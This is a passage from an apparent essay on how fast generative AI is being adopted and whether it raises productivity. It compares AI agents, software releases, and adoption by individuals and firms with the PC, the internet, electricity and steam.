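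Flawed requests may explain part of the agents' weakness at 80%. If 15% of requests are so vague or mistaken that nobody could fulfil them, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and reports that this doesn't change his conclusions much. Employers might also consider handling vague requests part of the job.

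The difference between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters for the pace of progress. A researcher can start four agents on a problem and keep the one good result if checking is quick, but a hospital or a bank often can't work that way.

### From more code to more software

Faster work on single tasks does not necessarily lead to more finished products. Baily and colleagues collect field studies in which AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive and let programmers complete a task almost 56% faster. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, batches of changes that programmers submit for review, doubled at one firm. These effects are large, but programmers can split the same work into more pull requests, and reviewers still have to read them.

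In results that MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

This pattern could arise if the work other than coding takes as long as before. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to writing code and 64 to planning, testing, review and agreeing on what to build. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the team can put out 30% more releases. Even if the coding took no time, the increase would be only 56%.

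Developers may also be putting more into each release, or writing code that they later throw away. Downloads have not risen, which suggests that users have not yet gained much from the extra software, though there is also a limit to how many programs people want to install.

OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its own research. Someone has to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the errors and fit the result into a major training run, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such counts because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort. For the same reason, METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving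 its models twice as fast is little evidence of how much other businesses have sped up their output.

### Adoption by people

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported the first nationally representative US survey of who uses generative AI. They compared its spread with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting years from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. The table uses their follow-up survey of August 2025.

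| Technology | Starting point | Share of US adults under 65 using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2022 | 54.6% |
| Internet | 1995 | 30.1% |
| Personal computer | 1981 | 19.7% |

Comparing technologies by years since their introduction is much fairer than comparing calendar years, but the result depends on the starting dates chosen. Apple and others were selling home computers in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's adoption look even slower. An earlier start for generative AI would instead narrow its lead. Developers could pay to use GPT-3 from June 2020. Counted from then, generative AI took about five years to reach 55%, and the Pew Research Center found that about half of US adults were using the internet in 2000, five years after 1995. 2022 is the better starting date because GPT-3 was hardly a mass-market product, but generative AI's lead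 over the internet depends on that choice.

Generative AI's faster adoption than the PC came mostly from use outside work. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's data for late 2024, adoption at work had been only about as fast as the PC's.

People who use a technology also may not use it much. The same late-2024 data suggest that generative AI was assisting with between 1% and 5% of all hours worked. A person who asks a chatbot for one recipe and a programmer who runs agents all day each count as one user. Similarly, one household with a computer in 1984 might have kept its accounts on it while another hardly used it.

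In science, too, generative AI has spread faster than earlier kinds of AI. *This Time Is Different* (2026) analysed 4.8 million academic papers published between 1950 and 2024, and compared generative AI with deep learning and with older methods of processing text (natural language processing). Generative AI became widespread within months instead of years. It also spread more evenly across disciplines, whereas the earlier methods stayed concentrated in fields closely tied to computer science.

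According to the study, this was because scientists could use generative AI without a specialist. Deep learning required them to understand how neural networks are built and trained, or to find a collaborator who did. Teams using generative AI were also smaller than those using the earlier methods, though small teams may have had more reason to try it.

This is good evidence that generative AI is easier to take up than earlier AI, but weaker evidence about technology in general, because the two earlier methods were unusually demanding. The gap between generative AI and email or the spreadsheet might be much smaller. The data also cover only about two years after ChatGPT's release, and they count papers that used AI rather than the discoveries that resulted.

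### Why fast sign-up is a weak test

People often cite ChatGPT's user numbers as proof that nothing has ever spread so quickly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

However, 100 million people signed up for Threads, Meta's social network for short posts, within five days of its launch in July 2023. On this measure Threads spread about twelve times as fast as ChatGPT, though hardly anyone thinks it was a more important invention. Threads grew so fast because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts.

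ChatGPT had a similar advantage. It was free and ran on phones and computers that people already owned, over connections they already paid for. The most basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, without a monitor. A family that wanted electric light in 1900 needed a power station nearby, a cable to the house and wiring in the walls. Generative AI therefore spread quickly largely because of the smartphone and the internet, which had taken decades to reach most homes. The comparison with the PC reflects how much easier it had become to distribute a new product, as well as demand for this one.

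Generative AI reached more of the population in three years than the PC or the internet did in the same time. But a free online service should be compared with other free online services, and among those a record for sign-ups means little. Continued and paid use are better tests. ChatGPT's weekly user count is more informative than its first 100 million users, because people have to come back to be counted each week.

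### Adoption by firms

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, a rate of six percentage points a year. Figures from before autumn 2025 aren't comparable, because the survey previously asked a narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services.

The survey counts firms, most of which are small, so the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI may be quite different. It also counts a firm as a user whether the firm has rebuilt its business around AI or just lets one manager use it to edit letters.

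The economic historian Paul David collected comparable figures for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half, an average rise of a little over two percentage points a year.

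AI's six points a year isn't directly comparable with David's much lower rate for electricity, because he measured how much of the factories' power came from electricity, not how many factories had an electric motor. If the Census Bureau measured the share of all work that AI does, the current figure would probably be far below 22%. Firms' adoption of AI could still turn out to be faster than electricity's on an equivalent measure, but nobody has published one yet.

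### The delay before productivity gains

Economists judge a general-purpose technology mainly by productivity, or output per hour of work. In the past, the gains came long after the invention.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, draws on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power noticeably raised British productivity only after 1830, although James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. The effect was delayed because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy, so even dramatic improvements in them hardly raised overall productivity.

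Electricity took about four decades to have a large effect on productivity. David found that productivity in American manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, and that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the speed-up. He stressed that existing factories worked well enough with steam, so owners had little reason to scrap sound buildings full of shafts and belts. The new layouts that Crawford describes therefore came mostly with new plants, which were built only as industries grew or old equipment wore out.

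Computers raised productivity faster. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. From about 1995 it grew by nearly 3% a year for roughly a decade, and economists attribute much of the acceleration to information technology.

| Technology | Starting point | Clear productivity gains | Delay |
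|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity | Edison's power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | From about 1995 | About 24 years |
| Computers | IBM PC, 1981 | From about 1995 | About 14 years |

The starting points are again open to argument, but the delays have become shorter on any reasonable choice of dates. Measured from Newcomen's engine of 1712, the delay for steam was almost 120 years. Kishtainy calls the speed and size of the gains from information technology unprecedented compared with the early impact of steam, which makes Solow's disappointment look premature. He expects AI to have its effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though it may not bring the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

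*This Time Is Different* gives a reason why the delay could be much shorter. If people can use generative AI without special skills or equipment, they avoid much of what held back the dynamo, such as having to wait for buildings to wear out. But the study is about adoption. To gain as much as the factories of the 1920s did, firms would probably also have to change who does what, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take as long as ever.

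The measured productivity gains are small so far. In late 2025 Kishtainy described AI's contribution to productivity as modest, and Baily and colleagues found only early signs of gains in the data. They cite a McKinsey survey from the same year in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, although many reported lower costs in particular departments.

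A modest effect is about what we should expect from the data on use. Workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's late-2024 survey reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all hours worked. If workers had spent all the saved time producing more, productivity would have been about 1.4% higher after two years, or 0.7% a year. US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so statisticians could easily have missed a gain of this size. Some people surely used the saved time to go home earlier, a benefit that output figures leave out.

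Reorganization can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Its output falls by a tenth that year, while hours worked stay the same. If the new methods later make everyone 30% more productive, the effort was well worth it, but anyone judging the firm after the first year would have concluded that AI made it less productive.

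Four years is long enough to judge how quickly people took up generative AI, but too short to judge what it will do for productivity. The electrical industry was four years old in 1886, and the IBM PC in 1985, and neither had yet clearly affected productivity. AI hasn't clearly done so by 2026 either, as both histories would lead us to expect. This is very weak evidence against the technology, but stronger evidence against the claim that the economy is already changing at an unprecedented speed.

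That claim can be tested against the PC, which took about 14 years to produce a clear rise in productivity growth, the shortest delay in the table. If generative AI produces a comparable rise before about 2036, it will have been faster than the PC.
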